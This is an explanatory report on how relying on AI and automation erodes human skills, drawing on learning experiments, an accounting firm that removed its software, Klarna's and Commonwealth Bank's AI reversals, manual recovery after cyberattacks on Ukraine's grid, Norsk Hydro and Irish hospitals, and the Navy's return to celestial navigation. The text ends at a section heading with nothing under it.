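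AI doesn't always have this effect on beginners. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) summarizes a trial in which 69 novice programmers aged 10 to 17 took lessons over ten sessions. Those who could use Codex, an AI that writes code, did far better during training. On a test without it, they scored 61.3 percent and the others scored 62.9 percent, a negligible difference. When both groups had to modify code a week later, the Codex users did slightly better, if anything.

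### Fractions after ten minutes with a chatbot

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, looked for an effect over a much shorter time. They recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments lasting about 15 minutes each. One group worked through problems with an AI assistant that already had the answers, and the other worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups the same three problems. People could skip a problem without penalty, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

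| Last three problems, without AI | Solved, AI group | Solved, others | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass by copying answers. In the second experiment, they screened everyone with a short test before the AI was available. The gap between the groups' solve rates shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in how often they skipped problems was no longer statistically significant.

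These experiments measured performance and persistence within a single session, so they are not evidence of a lasting loss of skill. Ten minutes is too short a time to forget how to add fractions. The people without AI had just practiced on 11 or 12 more problems, and the others had lost a convenient tool in the middle of a task that paid the same whether or not they tried. Liu and colleagues say they do not know whether the effect would last for hours or days.

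As with the programmers, the way people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 percent, almost the same as people who never had AI. The two groups had done about equally well on the test at the start, so a difference in ability is a less likely explanation. But again, people had chosen how to use the AI, so a difference in effort could still explain some of the gap.

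### A chatbot that withholds the answer

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) avoided this problem by randomly assigning different kinds of AI. The trial ran at a Turkish high school in the fall of 2023, with nearly 1,000 students and four 90-minute math sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practiced with an ordinary chatbot, others with a tutor version that gave hints without revealing the answer, and a third group without AI.

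During practice, students who used the ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better than those without AI, and students who used the tutor did 127 percent better. On a later exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17 percent lower than the students who had never had AI, while the tutor group did about as well as them. Practice results were therefore a poor guide to how well either group could work without AI.

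The effect of an ordinary chatbot also seems to show up outside experiments. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compared students' results before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. After the release, students did worse in supervised tests on word problems, which are easy to hand to a chatbot, but appeared to do better on them when unsupervised. The comparison covers a longer period than the experiments do, but it is weaker evidence about the cause because schooling changed in other ways after 2022, including through the lingering effects of the pandemic.

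In *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) followed undergraduates for seven weeks after a lesson that began with AI-assisted practice questions. After the lesson, they randomly assigned some students to regular sessions of recalling the material and let others study with AI however they liked. The recall group did better. So what students retain from the same AI-assisted lesson depends on how much they have to retrieve from memory afterwards.

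### Customer service during outages

Some workers have learned from AI and kept the benefit when it failed. *The Economics of Generative AI*, from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes customer-service staff who answered written questions with an AI that suggested replies. The AI had learned from successful conversations, so its suggestions passed on what the best workers did. During occasional outages, staff who had been using it still outperformed those who never had.

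Workers who had used the AI for only a month were hardly faster during an outage than before they got it, but after three months they were faster. The improvement came from those who had followed the AI's suggestions closely. These estimates are rough, because outages were rare and may have coincided with unusual questions. They also measure only how fast the staff finished a conversation, not how well they solved the customer's problem.

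Workers delegated much less here than in the other cases. They still read each question and decided what to send, and they ignored more than half of the AI's suggestions. When they did use one, they saw how the customer reacted. A new employee sitting beside an experienced colleague learns in much the same way. If the AI had answered customers by itself, the staff would probably have learned very little from it.

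### Which uses of AI cause the loss

People seem to lose most when AI gives them a finished answer to a problem they have not tried to solve. They lose little or nothing when they still have to do the reasoning and the AI gives hints or explains. The Turkish trial is the best evidence for this, because the researchers decided which kind of AI each student got. The programmers and the online participants show the same pattern, but they chose how to use the AI themselves.

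Making AI slightly harder to use may also help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a phase in which some could ask an AI for help. Their score rate improved by 1.95 points without AI, by 1.66 when asking was harder and by 1.32 when it was easy, but these differences could easily be due to chance. People consistently scored higher with AI than they later did without it, so an organization that wants to know whether its staff could take a function back has to test them with the AI off.

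The risk is clearest for people learning something new, including experienced professionals learning a new tool. The evidence is much weaker for people who already have a skill. The Polish doctors may have become less attentive when the AI was off, but the Norwegian doctors showed no significant loss after they stopped using it. No study has followed skilled workers who left a whole task to AI for years, and they would be the closest match for the pilots who had stopped navigating by radio beacon.

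### Never-skilling

A dental student who habitually has AI read X-rays may graduate without learning to read them. The commentary *AI In Dental Education* places much of the responsibility on the school. If students can pass their assessments with AI's help, the assessments don't show what they can do without it.

*AI as Teammate* calls skill decay the simplest of these problems to treat in principle, because people can resume the practice they gave up. Someone who never had the skill needs the full training, without the head start that people have when relearning.

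This matters more the longer a function stays with AI. Suppose a hospital department has 40 doctors with 40-year careers, and each year one retires and a new one joins. When AI takes over a task, all 40 can do it by hand. Assume that these doctors could regain the skill at any time with a month's refresher, while anyone who joins later would need a year's training. Taking the task back after five years would take 95 months of doctors' time (35 refreshers and five full trainings). After 20 years it would take 260 months, and after 40 years 480. If skill decay were the only problem, the total would never exceed 40 months.

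By the 40th year, nobody in the department would ever have done the task without AI, so nobody there could teach it. *Deskilling dilemma*, a short article on medical education, warns that hospitals could lose their collective expertise and their capacity to train people. Other hospitals might supply teachers, but probably not if they had all adopted AI at about the same time. Decay may therefore matter more than never-skilling if the AI fails suddenly next year, but less if people decide to take the function back decades from now.

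No one knows yet how much never-skilling will result from AI. The experiments with students and programmers lasted from a few minutes to a few weeks, so they cannot show whether small gaps in learning add up over a career or close once people start work. The colonoscopy studies provide no evidence about never-skilling, because every doctor in them had learned the procedure before using the AI. Even the least experienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 examinations.

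*Flight rules for clinical AI*, which draws lessons for medicine from aviation, suggests that hospitals might restrict trainees' access to AI until they have basic clinical competence. The Norwegian results are compatible with this, although the study did not test it. However, the less experienced doctors were the ones who benefited from the AI, finding polyps in about 40 of every 100 examinations instead of 32. A hospital that withheld AI from them could miss some polyps while they learned, unless a senior colleague also watched.

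## Companies that took work back from software

An accounting firm in Finland left part of its clients' tax work entirely to software for seven years, until managers removed the software and the accountants had to do the work themselves again. None of the studies of doctors and programmers followed people who had left a whole task to a machine for years.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs what happened from 25 interviews with 16 people, most of them accountants and managers at the firm. The firm had nearly 1,000 employees and annual revenue of about €130 million. The unit in the study kept the books of other companies, including energy companies with large and complicated assets. The software applied accounting and tax rules that its maker had programmed and kept up to date, so it was not AI in today's sense.

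### What the software did

A fixed asset is something a company buys and uses for years, such as a machine or a building. The company spreads the cost over those years, which accountants call depreciation. Tax rules may spread the cost differently from the company's own accounts, and somebody has to keep track of the difference.

Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000. Its accounts spread the cost evenly over ten years, or €10,000 a year, while the tax rules let it deduct 25 percent of the remaining value each year. In the first year the deduction is €25,000, which is €15,000 more than the expense in the accounts. In the second year the deduction is €18,750, which adds €8,750 and brings the total difference to €23,750. If nobody records these differences, the client's accounts and tax forms no longer match, and the mismatch becomes harder to trace with each additional year and machine.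 Finnish law gives little practical guidance on this, so accountants learn it mainly by doing it.

In 2008 the firm installed a program made for this work. Accountants entered the price of each asset and chose a depreciation method. The program then calculated the depreciation, recorded the differences and produced a report laid out like the tax agency's own form. It even supplied answers to questions the agency was likely to ask, and one accountant simply pasted them into her replies. (In an earlier paper on the same firm, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, described more than a decade of use, starting in 2005. The 2023 dates draw on more interviews and are probably more reliable.)

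The firm took precautions. It appointed a "key user" of the program, an accountant who attended outside courses and taught the others. The program also had a help function that showed how it had reached each figure. But the other accountants did not have to attend the outside courses, and nobody checked what they knew. One recalled tuning out during internal training because the program already took account of every change in the law. The accountants seldom used the help function. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues think it may even have made them rely on the program more, because they knew they could look up an explanation if they needed one.

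### Work nobody knew about

In 2015 managers decided to run the whole company on a single accounting system. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to manage those assets in Excel. They had asked for certain features beforehand, but they could not list everything the old program did. One accountant told Rinta-Kahila and colleagues that the planners had decided to leave out the function that recorded depreciation differences, which had been described as a "luxury feature".

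The key user disliked the decision to drop the program and left the firm soon afterwards. After that, nobody recorded the differences, because the remaining accountants did not know that the program had been recording them or that anyone needed to. Some months after the switch, clients and the tax agency began asking why the balance sheets did not match. The two papers differ on how long the problem lasted. In the earlier one, an accountant remembers noticing it only after a year, and the researchers write that the differences had gone unrecorded for two years. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures again. An accountant said the firm would have faced sanctions if it had not corrected them.

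The pilots who got lost without their computer knew that they had to navigate, whereas these accountants had lost track of what their job included. An ordinary skills test might well have missed this, since an examiner can only test tasks that somebody remembers. The firm still had some of the knowledge, because the head of the unit was highly proficient in fixed-asset accounting, but she didn't prepare the reports. She was surprised to find that her accountants could explain a number only by saying that it came from the program's report.

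Skill decay and never-skilling both contributed. One accountant had been at the firm for 15 years and knew the work well before the firm introduced the program, but afterwards she felt unsure how to do it. Another had never managed fixed assets without the program, so she had no manual skill to lose, according to the 2018 paper.

### How the accountants relearned it

The firm first needed correct tax reports, so it hired consultants from the program's maker to produce them. The consultants used a spreadsheet model to trace the missing differences back through the accounts. The firm also paid them to help with its hardest cases.

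The accountants could still open the old program offline and look up long-standing clients. They exported its spreadsheets and worked backward from the figures to find out how it had calculated them, which let them solve some of the simpler cases. They also studied the program's manual and the tax regulations, and asked colleagues in other departments how to interpret the law. The firm ran workshops on example cases and sent the accountants to courses at the chamber of commerce, this time making attendance compulsory. Finally, the accountants wrote their own manuals so the firm would not depend on one person's memory again.

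Three experienced accountants were still struggling with the work in November 2016. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues found that skills were clearly improving by the middle of 2017, roughly two years after the firm removed the program, but had not necessarily returned to their old level.

The firm was also lucky in some ways. Its old data was still readable, and the program's vendor was still in business and willing to help a former customer. A firm that had lost both would probably have needed much longer. The accountants could also correct mistakes in a tax report later, which pilots and surgeons usually cannot do with theirs.

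Accountants had to relearn the manual work, and it also took more time. Before the switch, the accountant with 15 years at the firm spent most of her day on basic accounting and some of it on fixed assets. Afterward, fixed assets took up most of her time. Her manager told Rinta-Kahila and colleagues that this work used up almost the entire profit margin, and he was deeply frustrated that the firm had not replaced the program with an equivalent one. But he also called the change a "return to the roots", because accountants who understood the work could tell when a number looked wrong. The firm later tried to automate some of the repetitive steps in the new system, but still expected the whole team to know how the work was done.

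### Two loops of skill erosion

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss by two self-reinforcing loops. In the first, an individual accountant hands the task to the program because it is tedious. The program is reliable, so the accountant gradually stops following its calculations, keeping up with tax law and checking its reports, and loses skill as a result. Doing the task by hand becomes harder, which makes the program even more attractive.

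The second loop involves the managers, who set up training to protect the accountants' skill. The program saves time, so the firm gets more done and the managers see no sign of a problem. Training takes time and has no visible benefit while the program works, so they do not insist on it. The accountants then pay even less attention and rely on the program more. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* describes something close to the first loop, but the second helps explain why the firm's precautions failed.

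Both loops adapt a pattern that the management writer Peter Senge calls "shifting the burden", in which a quick fix weakens the lasting solution. Someone who fights tiredness with coffee, for example, may put off sleeping properly. The quick fix isn't always a mistake. The researchers recommend that accountants keep engaging with the work while the program does most of it, not that firms give up automation. They also expect the managers' loop to be weaker in professions under strong outside pressure to stay competent, such as medicine.

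The evidence for the loops is limited. Only four of the people interviewed had lost skill themselves, and the 2018 paper relied on just three who had used both systems. Nobody ever measured the accountants' skill. The researchers relied on what people remembered, in some cases as late as 2020, and they cannot say whether most of the loss came in the first year or the seventh. They showed the model to other professional accountants, who found it relevant and easy to understand, but this does not test whether it is correct.

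The case also involves just one firm, which the researchers found by chance while studying automation more generally. One of them, Esko Penttinen, said in an interview that companies are usually reluctant to discuss such failures (Athow, 2025, *Researchers warn that skill erosion caused by AI could have a devastating...*), so similar cases may be common but hidden. But the researchers would not have noticed a firm that removed a program without trouble, so the case cannot show how often taking work back goes badly.

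### Klarna

The best-known recent reversal involving AI is at Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers buy now and pay later. In early 2024 it introduced a customer-service chatbot built with OpenAI's technology. In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said the chatbot handled two-thirds of customer-service chats and customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents. He expected it to save the company $40 million that year.

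In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that putting too much weight on cost had led to "lower quality" and that the company was recruiting people again (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*). Klarna had just two new agents at that point, working freelance in a pilot scheme that let them choose their own hours, though many news stories described the company as replacing its AI with people. A spokesperson said Klarna was "very much still AI-first" and was still not replacing other employees who left.

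Klarna had also never stopped using human agents. It needed about 3,000 on average before the chatbot and a little over 2,000 afterwards. The chatbot handled two-thirds of the chats, but the need for agents fell by only about a quarter, probably because the chatbot got the quick questions. Siemiatkowski has said that many customers only wanted to know whether they had paid, and Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested the chatbot, found that it recited the company's documents and soon passed him on to a person. The remaining agents therefore kept practicing on the harder cases.

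In May 2025 Klarna was still outsourcing to "the few thousand human agents" whom Siemiatkowski hoped eventually to replace with the new scheme, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. He was mostly planning to replace one group of people with another. *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* (Mousicos, 2025) reports that he called the change a shift in priorities and denied that it was a reversal on AI.

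By November 2025, Klarna's chief executive was claiming that its AI did the work of 853 human agents, up from 700 at the start of the year, according to GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). In an interview covered by Customer Experience Dive in 2026, he said that the AI answered the easy questions and that human help was becoming a "VIP experience". Klarna was recruiting some of its human agents from among its customers, and he said people who dealt with them were extremely satisfied.

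Almost all of these figures come from Klarna or its chief executive, who had reasons to make the technology sound impressive before the company sold shares to the public in September 2025. His claims about quality are also hard to reconcile. In 2024 he said the chatbot satisfied customers as well as human agents did and cut repeat inquiries by 25 percent, but a year later he complained of lower quality. Both could be true if the chatbot handled easy questions well while customers with hard ones struggled to get good help, but he has not published figures that would show this.

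Klarna may find a future reversal harder. Fortune (2026) reports that Siemiatkowski expects the company's own workforce to shrink from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, because about 20 percent of employees leave each year. If everyone is equally likely to leave, only about a quarter of today's employees would remain after six years. Some functions could then lose nearly everyone who had done them without AI. Klarna presents its smaller workforce as a success, reporting that headcount had fallen by 49 percent since late 2022 and that revenue per employee had risen 3.6 times.

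### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, told a union that it would cut 90 jobs. It planned to replace 45 of them with an AI voice bot that answered customers' calls, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, ITPro reported. The bank withdrew the 45 cuts within weeks.

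The Finance Sector Union disputed the bank's reasoning. In *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, it said that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. It took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. The bank then told Information Age that it had not adequately considered "all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. It apologized and let the workers keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a payout.

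The bank did not explain what it had overlooked. Both accounts of the calls may be right, because a bot can handle 2,000 calls a week while the number that still need a person rises. The bank caught its mistake before the workers had left, so they could carry on in their jobs. The 45 jobs were less than 2 percent of its 2,400 contact-center staff. The union was trying to save jobs, but its pressure also preserved the bank's fallback capacity.

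### What made the difference

| | Finnish accounting firm | Klarna | Commonwealth Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work given to software | Fixed-asset accounting | Two-thirds of customer chats | Some customer calls |
| What the company reversed | Removed the program | Began recruiting its own human agents but used AI more | Canceled job cuts |
| When | After seven years | After just over a year | Within weeks of announcing the cuts |
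| People affected | A small group of accountants | Two new agents at first | 45 employees |
| Time to regain the ability | About two years, perhaps not fully | None, since people had never stopped | None, since the staff had not left |

Commonwealth Bank could move faster because trained people were still available among its own employees. Klarna also moved faster, and thousands of agents were still answering its customers, so it could have asked its contractors for more. Neither company had to rebuild an ability it had lost, so these cases don't show how long that would take in customer service.

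The jobs also differ greatly in how long they take to learn. Klarna recruits customers as agents because they already know the product, which suggests that new people can learn at least some of the work fairly quickly. McDonald's ended an AI system for taking drive-through orders after three years, according to Ivanova. Its restaurant staff could presumably learn to take orders quickly. Fixed-asset accounting takes much longer to learn. A company may therefore not need a reserve of trained people for simple jobs, as long as it can train new ones before customers lose patience.

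Hiring alone would not have solved the Finnish firm's problem either. Some companies still managed fixed assets by hand, and an accountant hired from one of them would probably have known that someone had to record the depreciation differences, and might have noticed the gap sooner. But the new accountant would still have had to work out what the program had done for each client over seven years. The old data and the vendor's consultants were valuable because they supplied this history.

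Companies that do depend on hiring to take work back need other employers to keep using people. ITPro's *Klarna's AI assistant is doing the work of 700 people* reports that Klarna's contractors employed 200,000 people and that the agents Klarna no longer needed would move to other clients. The 700 jobs were 0.35 percent of that workforce, so the contractors could easily find those agents other work, and Klarna could probably have hired people with similar experience later. If every client had cut its agents by the same proportion as Klarna did, the contractors would have had about 47,000 people without work. Many would have found other jobs, and a company that wanted its agents back a few years later would have had to compete for the rest. Siemiatkowski said in 2024 that the displaced agents would find other work in the short term but that society needed to consider what would happen as more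 companies adopted the technology.

News reports can make taking work back from software look easier than it is. Information Age lists Klarna among companies that rehired staff they had replaced with AI, but Klarna says the human agents had never been its employees and the chatbot had caused no layoffs. The same article says that IBM rehired staff after replacing much of its human resources division with AI, but it does not say how many or whether they were the same people. A company that hires for new jobs after cutting others has not necessarily taken the old work back.

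## Power grids, factories and hospitals forced back to manual work

Cyberattacks have forced electricity utilities in Ukraine, a Norwegian aluminum company and Ireland's health service back to manual work within hours. Unlike the Finnish accounting firm, which knew in advance that it would lose its old program, these organizations had no warning, so the attacks were unplanned tests of their fallback capacity. They had more time to react than a pilot whose autopilot disconnects, but they had to work by hand for weeks or months.

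### Ukraine's power utilities

On December 23, 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. They remotely opened breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect circuits, at more than 50 substations, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). They also disabled equipment that the control rooms needed to close the breakers again, so the companies sent crews to close them by hand.

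The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organization, found that all customers had power again within three to six hours. The attack on one of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, began at about 3:30 in the afternoon and disconnected 30 substations, cutting power to 80,000 customers. The company had reconnected everyone by 6:56 that evening.

Closing breakers by hand worked partly because a breaker stays where someone leaves it. SANS notes that a local grid without its central control system keeps delivering power, though at greater risk, until something changes the state of a circuit. A substation mostly needs someone to go there, close the right breakers and return if there is another fault, whereas an aircraft needs someone to control it all the time.

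The crews also had the skill to work by hand. Lee and Conway, who helped investigate the attack, write in *Ten Years After Ukraine’s Power Grid Cyberattack* that the operators "still knew how to run things manually" and already knew what to do after a lightning strike or an equipment failure. Suzanne Spaulding, a US homeland security official quoted by E&E News, credited the people who got into trucks and knew where to go. They also needed breakers they could close by hand, and the Ukrainian substations still had manual controls from Soviet times.

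The utilities had kept their manual fallback largely because they had not finished automating, and it does not seem to have been a deliberate reserve. Fairley's *Unplugging From Digital Controls to Safeguard Power Grids* attributes the short blackout to the grid's "relatively shallow level of digital automation". Lee and Conway say people often misread the six-hour recovery as a defensive success.

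The circumstances were also fairly favorable. Sobczak and Behr (2016) report in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* that the temperature reached the 50s Fahrenheit in much of the country that day, while Kyiv averages 28 degrees in December. Many of the customers lived in rural areas and were used to power cuts, and hospitals had backup generators.

The utilities had the skills and the staff, but they could no longer monitor the network in real time, and the attackers had also disrupted their telephones. Restoring monitoring took far longer than restoring power. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, a US government alert based on interviews with the companies' staff, described all three utilities as still running under "constrained operations" about two months later. Idaho National Laboratory reports that after more than two months they were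 working the substations by hand and could not operate the breakers remotely. Sobczak and Behr explain that the companies could not trust their networks enough to return to normal. Lee and Conway put the loss of automation at almost a year. This is compatible with the two-month figure, which describes conditions in early 2016, not when manual operation ended.

Running by hand for that long takes a lot of people. Staffing one post around the clock means covering 168 hours a week, which takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If 50 substations had all needed someone on site at all times, the companies would have needed 210 people, before allowing for holidays and illness. A utility can manage with far fewer by leaving most substations empty and sending a crew when something goes wrong, but then each fault takes longer to fix.

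### Whether a more automated grid could recover by hand

Soon after the attack, SANS warned that utilities more reliant on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems this way. Some American officials and executives were more confident. Tom Fanning, then head of the utility Southern Company, told a conference that the power industry could run manually because "We used to do it." But many of the people who did it have presumably retired.

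Three grid security experts, Michael Assante, Tim Roxey and Andy Bochman, had made a similar point shortly before the attack. E&E News recounts their story of "Fred", a worker from a generation ago who slept at the substation with his dog and changed settings when told to. They argued that the most important parts of the grid might need workers like Fred again, or controls that nobody can reach from outside, which would give the same protection. Marty Edwards, who led the US government's response team for attacks on industrial control systems, thought manual control would be easier to maintain in one small region than across several states.

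The US National Academies' *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017) says that a utility may be able to operate without its digital controls, but if it can't, it might have to run only part of its grid. Crews would have to go out to check switch settings and whether lines were live. Staff who know the utility's control system would be very hard to replace in a crisis. These systems differ so much between utilities, and their documentation is so uneven, that outside experts could do routine jobs but would need time before they could help with anything harder.

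The three Ukrainian companies only distributed power locally, so their recovery leaves open whether a national grid could be run by hand. That would also require matching supply with demand across the whole network almost instantly, which crews in trucks can't do. The Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Ukraine's Electric Grid* (2024) notes that some observers credit skilled use of manual overrides for Ukraine's resilience to cyberattacks, but finds it unclear how far American utilities and officials have prepared to run a damaged grid for long periods. Their exercises often start with everything working, including communications, which the Ukrainian crews could not rely on.

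According to Kauffman, in *The ‘MacGyver Project’*, US utilities are now working out how to operate the grid without its digital layer, and want to keep the "pistol grip" handles that let a person open or close a circuit at a substation. Not everyone wants to bring back manual controls. Cris Thomas, a security strategist, called it "a step backward" to pursue them instead of better digital defenses. Eric Spiegel, then head of Siemens USA, which sells grid equipment, said a smarter grid would help prevent blackouts. He may well be right about ordinary blackouts, but a utility can automate its switches without removing the handles.

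### Norsk Hydro's factories

On March 19, 2019, a cyberattack disabled computer systems across Norsk Hydro, an aluminum producer with 35,000 employees in 40 countries. Production lines stopped at some of its 170 plants, while others switched to manual operation (Briggs, 2019, *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*).

How well a plant coped depended largely on what it made. Hydro's power stations, bauxite mines and alumina refineries ran normally. The plants that produce the basic metal also kept up normal production, but with more manual work, and the rolling mills were doing the same within days, after some stoppages on the first day. Extruded Solutions, the largest business area, which makes aluminum parts to customers' specifications, was the worst affected. Hydro said on the first day that several plants had stopped temporarily because they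 could not connect to their production systems.

Three days after the attack, Extruded Solutions was running at about half its normal capacity, according to Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 22*. Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 26* reported that three of its four units had reached 70 to 80 percent a week after the attack, but that the fourth, which makes building systems, was "almost at a standstill". The next day that unit was at around 20 percent, according to Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 27*. Hydro's *Update on cyber attack April 1* described Extruded Solutions as close to normal, with many workarounds that varied from plant to plant. Three and a half weeks after the attack, the metal plants and rolling mills still needed more manual work than usual.

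These differences probably arose because some plants needed more information about current orders than others. A smelter makes much the same metal every day, so its workers know what to do next. Extruded Solutions has more than 30,000 customers, and someone who can run an extrusion press still has to know which part to make, in what quantity and for whom. Those orders were stored in the computers, although most of the skill needed to fill them was still on site.

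Printouts filled part of this gap. At a tube plant in Lichtervelde, Belgium, a long-serving sales manager had printed the entire order book hours before the company identified the attack, according to Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack*. The plant built a complete manual system around that printout. The timing was lucky. If the printout had been a month old, the plant would have had to piece together a month of changes from memory and phone calls. By contrast, a team in Hamburg had printed lists of its 16,000 spare parts months earlier as part of an emergency plan. Such lists change much more slowly than orders do.

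Workers elsewhere pulled old manuals out of filing cabinets, and the company called in retired employees. Retirees can supply tacit knowledge, but only while they are well enough and willing to come. Their successors may not have the same skills, a problem Bainbridge warned about with former manual operators.

Part of Hydro's recovery still relied on digital tools. In Denmark, IT staff bought a server and 25 PCs, wrote a new program for the shop floor and installed it at four plants. In Britain, technical staff drew plans with pencils and rulers, but customers received some of them by WhatsApp. Hydro's production figures therefore probably overstate what its plants could have made with people and paper alone.

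Hydro put the cost of the first full week at 300 to 350 million Norwegian kroner, mostly from lost margins and sales volumes at Extruded Solutions. Hydro's *Fourth quarter 2019 firm response in weak markets* estimated the cost for the whole year at 650 to 750 million kroner. Roughly half of that came in the first week, when the plants had the least time to organize. By the end of the year, Hydro had booked 187 million kroner in insurance compensation and expected more.

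The lost output is harder to estimate. First-quarter sales of extruded products fell 8 percent from a year earlier, to 333,000 tonnes, according to Argus' *Hydro to review strategy after 1Q earnings plunge*. That is a drop of about 29,000 tonnes, but the attack affected only the last 13 days of the quarter. If output averaged 60 percent of normal over those days, the attack would have cut the quarter's output by about 6 percent, so some of the fall in sales probably had another cause.

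### Ireland's hospitals

On May 14, 2021, Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive, shut down its computer systems nationwide because of a ransomware attack. In such attacks, criminals scramble data and demand money to unlock it. Hospitals went back to pen and paper. They kept emergency care going but canceled many outpatient appointments and scans. The Rotunda, a maternity hospital in Dublin, canceled outpatient visits except for urgent cases and women at least 36 weeks pregnant.

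Doctors and nurses still had the skills to treat patients but, like the staff at Hydro, they had lost their records. They often could not look up a patient's history, earlier scans or test results, and somebody had to carry or telephone results that normally appeared on a screen. Because the work was slower, hospitals did less of it. This protects urgent patients but delays care for those whose appointments can wait, and some of them become urgent if they wait long enough.

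The attackers handed over the decryption key after six days without payment, but the health service needed until September 21, more than four months after the attack, to decrypt all its servers. In an independent review for the health service's board, the consulting firm PwC concluded that recovery would have taken considerably longer without the key. It found that no single senior executive had been responsible for cybersecurity, and it recommended a program to prepare clinical services to continue through this kind of disruption. The weakest part of the fallback was therefore the organization's preparation, and staff had to work out many of their arrangements after the computers were off.

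Going back to paper is harder for people who have never used it. In May 2024, a ransomware attack cut off Ascension, a US network of about 140 hospitals, from its electronic patient records, and the network didn't restore them everywhere until mid-June. Most American hospitals had adopted such records in the decade after 2009, so a nurse who qualified in 2020 may never have kept a paper chart on a ward. She would know how to care for patients, but not which form to use to order a blood test or how the ward makes sure that a doctor has seen the result. Software may also have warned her about allergies and wrong doses, which staff working on paper have to remember to check for themselves.

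This is a fairly mild form of never-skilling, because a colleague can teach paper charting in far less time than it takes to learn colonoscopy or fixed-asset accounting. The gap is most dangerous in the first days, when everyone is busy and the older nurses who could teach the paper system also have to run it.

### Emergency work and lasting manual operation

An organization can survive an emergency by letting work pile up. Suppose that people working by hand handle a share *v* of the normal volume for *t* days. Then

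backlog = (1 − *v*) × *t* days of normal work.

If staff working manually handle 75 percent of the normal volume, two weeks of manual work leave a backlog of three and a half normal days' work. If the restored system can handle 10 percent more than the normal volume, it clears that backlog in 35 days. After four months of manual work, the backlog would be about 30 days' work and take 300 days to clear. If the system never comes back, the backlog grows until the organization hires more people or takes on less work. To keep up with the normal volume by hiring, it would need a third more workers.

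People will work overtime and put up with confusion for a few weeks, but few will do it for years. Customers who forgive a late delivery after an attack will eventually go elsewhere if the delays continue. A printed order book is most useful on the first day, because every later order and change has to be recorded by hand. Taking a function back for good requires a budget, a supply of newly trained workers and a permanent way of keeping those records.

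None of these organizations tried to give up automation permanently. They worked by hand while they repaired or replaced the software, and went back to it as soon as they could trust it. The Ukrainian utilities came closest to lasting manual operation because they went without automation for so long, but they too were waiting for it to return.

A planned return to manual work would be easier in some ways, because an organization that chose its own date could export its data and train its staff beforehand, and start in a quiet season. An organization that struggles in the first week after an attack might therefore still be able to take the function back with a year's preparation. Coping well for a week, however, is weak evidence that an organization could keep the work going for ten years.

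The software in these cases mostly carried information and commands, while nurses, line crews and other workers still did much of the skilled work. The printed order book was enough to restart the plant in Lichtervelde because the workers there still knew how to make the tubes. An organization that had also handed over the skilled work would need much more than its records to return to manual work.

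## Militaries that teach navigation without GPS again

A navy has to assume that an enemy will attack the systems it depends on, whereas a hospital may go decades without a serious cyberattack. Satellite navigation is an obvious target because GPS receivers rely on faint radio signals, which an enemy can jam with noise or spoof by sending false ones. The US Navy nevertheless stopped teaching most of its officers to navigate by the stars, and later brought the training back before any attack had forced it to.

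### Finding a position from the stars

A sextant is a handheld instrument that measures the angle between the horizon and a star, a planet, the moon or the sun. At any given second, each star is directly above one point on the earth, and a published almanac tells the navigator where that point is. The lower the star appears in the sky, the farther the ship is from that point:

distance in nautical miles = 60 × (90° − the star's angle above the horizon).

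If a star is 50° above the horizon, the ship is 2,400 nautical miles from the point on Earth directly beneath the star, somewhere on a circle around that point. A second star gives another circle, which crosses the first in two places. These are usually so far apart that the navigator knows which one is right.

An error of a sixtieth of a degree in the angle moves the circle by one nautical mile. Because the earth turns, a watch that is four seconds wrong can move it just as far. A skilled navigator can get within about 1.5 miles, according to Ryan Rogers, a Naval Academy instructor quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* (2015). GPS is accurate to within feet. An error of 1.5 miles hardly matters in the middle of an ocean, but it could wreck a ship near a coast. Celestial navigation also fails under thick cloud.

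### Why the Navy stopped and started again

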